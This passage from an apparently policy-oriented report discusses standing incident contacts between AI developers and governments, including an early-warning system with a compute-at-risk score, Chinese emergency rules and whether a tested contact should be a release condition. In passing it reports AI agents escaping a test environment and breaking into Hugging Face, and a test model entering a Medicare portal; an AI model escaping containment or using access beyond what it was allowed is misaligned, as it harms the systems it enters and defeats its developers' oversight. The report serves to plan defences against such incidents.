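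The evidence for the idea comes mainly from other fields. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players stop contributing to a common fund when they do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they all want to avoid it. Clear triggers might help AI companies cooperate for the same reason, though a laboratory game with small stakes is very different from a company's decision about whether to admit a break-in. Mengesha calls the proposed registry of if-then plans tentative, and a filed plan can be an empty promise until a drill tests it. The proposal is still useful for a standing contact because the two sides could exchange a single page of such plans now, without waiting for a registry.

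### An early-warning system for unreleased models

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, before or without public release. The model that entered the Medicare portal was of this kind. Mehta chose these models because companies often run their most capable models internally first, while most rules take effect only at release.

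In the first part of the system, company staff, contractors, outside researchers and government testers send structured reports to a national coordinator. The coordinator sorts them by how much the model could affect, whether the problem is confirmed, and whether other companies have reported similar signs. It then passes each report to a working group for that kind of threat, which already has a written plan. A host government with only bilateral contacts would have trouble spotting a technique that works against several developers' agents, because each company knows only its own case.

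Each country or bloc would have its own coordinator, such as the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. The coordinators would use the same reporting format and recognise one another's arrangements, roughly as bank supervisors do under the Basel standards. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports. The bureau administers export controls for the Commerce Department, which cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a foreign government might well doubt that it would pass warnings on quickly. Mehta presents the choice as a hypothesis to test and notes that the bureau has no mandate to collect incident reports.

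The second part of the system sets how strictly a developer must control a model. The main score is called effective compute-at-risk:

$ECAR = C \times A \times R$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model. $A$ measures how independently the model can act, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and $R$ measures how many users and connected systems it could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model. Both $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1. A model with a high score would have tighter network isolation, fewer tools and more independent audits.

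A government could use the same score, instead of a release date, to decide when a developer needs a working contact. But the score is reliable only if the company knows what its model can reach. Suppose a developer is testing a model at the frontier of computing power ($C = 1$) that acts very independently ($A = 0.9$), and believes it has contained the model, so that $R = 0.05$. The score is 0.045. A public chatbot with half the computing power, little independence ($A = 0.3$) and the widest reach ($R = 1$) scores 0.15, more than three times as much. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, so if the company had estimated their reach beforehand, the estimate would have been far too low.

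Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum value of $R$ for highly capable models. With a minimum of 0.2, the test model in the example would score 0.18 and overtake the chatbot. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the ranking depends on the minimum the coordinator sets. The first run with tools and an open internet connection is a safer trigger for setting up a contact, however well the developer thinks it has contained the model.

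Another of Mehta's measures, which bears on the testing agreements, counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave and weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model counts as 1, and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. Under these weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, Singapore's testers would need five hours with a launched model to match one hour by equally independent testers with full access. A host government that cannot get early access for its own institute therefore has more reason to arrange help from an institute that has it.

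### Emergency planning in China

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 set out how providers of generative AI should handle emergencies. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

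Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require developers to keep the kind of safety policy that Mengesha criticises as incomplete. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas an incident contact is more like a fire escape. The two proposals are compatible because a company that already tests for dangerous capabilities can call its contact when a test gives a bad result.

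A foreign developer's first contact in China would most likely be the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT. It helped write the country's AI safety framework and does the same kind of work as the CSIRTs that developers would call elsewhere. A shared severity scale would help both sides, because duty officers in Beijing and San Francisco could agree that an event was "level two" before they agreed on its cause. Mengesha points out that the nuclear agency's standard classification does this for reactor accidents.

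The clearest Chinese call for cross-border work is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The Beijing-based organisation assessed how ready 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI at the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found marked gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. It recommends coordinated incident reporting and joint response but does not specify who should contact whom.

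The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed private contacts between companies and governments. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, along with researchers from Britain, France and Germany, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A joint exercise for Chinese and American developers would therefore need an organiser that the American companies also trusted.

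### A sequence to complete before release

Nobody has published a complete procedure for setting up a standing contact, but the proposals and the existing alert networks supply the parts.

1. Map the authorities. The government lists the bodies that might need a warning and checks each for the qualities that Kolt and colleagues look for in a recipient. The company lists its own teams that might learn of an incident. The two sides then compare lists, so that the company's idea of its "technical counterparties" matches the government's.
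2. Name the posts and their substitutes. Mengesha draws this from nuclear safety, public health and critical infrastructure, where governments assign responsibility for coordinating a response before a crisis.
3. Agree triggers and terms. Mengesha's if-then plans provide the form. Protection for reports can follow the Australian review's fourth recommendation, once a law exists. Where the company and the government have a general MOU, they can attach the terms to it as a detailed arrangement, as the Australian officials envisaged.
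4. Exchange keys and telephone numbers. This is everyday practice among computer security teams.
5. Send a test message at an unannounced hour, as the UN does with its cyber directory. A test of the Services Australia mailbox in May 2026 could have shown that nobody read it at night and sent OpenAI to the operations centre instead.
6. Run an exercise. Mengesha would use drills to improve the scenarios, and Mehta would test the early-warning system with one team playing the attacker and another the defender.
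7. Review the arrangement after staff changes. Mehta's reporting format gets a review at least once a year, with a faster route for urgent changes. A contact list needs the same, plus a check whenever a named person leaves.

The parties can set up and test the contact while they negotiate its terms. Mapping and naming contacts, exchanging keys and making a first test call could probably take two or three weeks if both sides cooperate. Agreeing on terms takes longer. An Australian assistant minister was discussing the MOU with Amodei on 18 February 2026, six weeks before it was signed, even though it is not binding. If the parties wait for the lawyers to finish before making the test call, a model may launch while the number is still untested. It is better to make the call first, with an interim understanding that either side can use the line for a bare warning.

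The government's steps on the list are harder to staff. After Australia announced its new rules, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who would test models and investigate serious incidents were "in the plan". Without such people, a government can complete every step and still have nobody on duty who can understand the first incident call.

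### Should a working contact be a condition of release?

A government could refuse to let a developer launch in its market until a test call has succeeded. The main argument for this is that the government has more leverage before launch, when the company wants its permission and loses money with every day of delay. After launch, customers depend on the product, and suspending it hurts them too. In Singapore, people use Anthropic's Claude nearly six times as much as expected for its population, and more than 1,500 of the government's own technical staff write software with it. Its ministers would now find it painful to threaten a suspension because a contact number was missing.

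The Anthropic agreements show that governments don't always use that leverage for safety. Australia signed while the company was preparing to open a Sydney office, and Singapore signed just before an office opening, so both had leverage. But Australia's officials put investment first, and neither government is known to have obtained an incident contact. Making the contact a legal condition would stop ministers from trading it for a data centre.

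Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. So a large country can run such a system for general-purpose chatbots. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese rules focus mostly on content and security and less on catastrophic risks. A test call would be far easier to pass than that assessment, and its result would be harder to dispute because it depends only on whether someone answers.

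The leverage depends on the size of the market. A developer that earns $100 million a year in a country loses about $3.8 million if its launch slips by two weeks, which is reason enough to appoint a duty officer. One that earns $1 million there loses about $38,000 and might decide not to release the model there at all, so a small state that imposes the condition could have to go without the model.

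It would also take up that state's staff time. If an official needed 40 hours to map the state's own authorities and another 25 hours of calls, terms and tests for each developer, setting up contacts with six developers would take 190 hours, almost five weeks of one person's work. If neighbouring countries adopted the same standard terms and the time per developer fell to 10 hours, the total would be 100 hours. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that small states should copy a larger country's terms and accept its test results where they can.

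Delaying a launch can harm safety as well as business. IMDA argued in June that giving trusted partners earlier access to powerful models lets them strengthen their defences against attackers who use AI. If a country delays a launch because its own ministry has not chosen a contact, its hospitals and banks go without tools that attackers elsewhere may already have. A fair condition would therefore also bind the government, allowing the launch to go ahead if nobody on its side answers the company's test call within, say, ten working days.

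The strongest objection to checking for contacts before release is that many incidents involve models with no national launch. Such a check would not have covered the test model that entered the Medicare portal, and a government has no launch to delay when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Requiring a contact before release could mostly work for unreleased models too, if the condition applied to the company. Australians had been using ChatGPT for more than three years when the break-in happened. If Australia had required a working contact before OpenAI sold its first subscription there, and had tested it every year, the security team would have had a number to call in August 2026. The rule would have to state that the contact covers everything the company runs, including test models. The authorised representative's duties under the EU's AI Act are probably not that broad.

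The objection remains strong for developers that release open-weight models but sell nothing in the country. A government can reach some of them indirectly, through the cloud companies that host their models for local customers. It could require each host to keep its own contact and to know whom to call at the developer. Mengesha's registry would include cloud providers for a similar reason. People who run the model on their own machines would remain out of reach, as would a foreign company that tests agents on the open internet without selling anything abroad. Only a reporting duty based on an incident's effects, or help from the developer's home government, could cover those cases.

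Governments can also write the requirement into their purchasing contracts. Such a clause binds the company, needs no new law and works for products already on the market. Australia's MOU gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, but a clause that applied to every AI supplier would not favour anyone. A government that buys little would have little influence this way, though even a modest contract gives it a reason to ask for a contact.

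The delay a government should accept depends on what the company agrees to in return. In the Medicare case, a three-day deadline for the first warning would have saved about three times as much time as a contact alone. Delaying a useful product for weeks to obtain only a contact would not be worthwhile. A condition is more useful if it also requires the company to accept a deadline for its first warning, and agreeing on that deadline need not take long if the government publishes a standard one for all companies.

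None of the six obligations that Australia has announced for companies wishing to operate there requires a standing contact, and the planned penalties for failing to notify "rapidly" would apply only after an incident. The drafters could add a seventh obligation, requiring each company to keep a tested contact for all its models, released or not, and the new regulator to keep one for each company.
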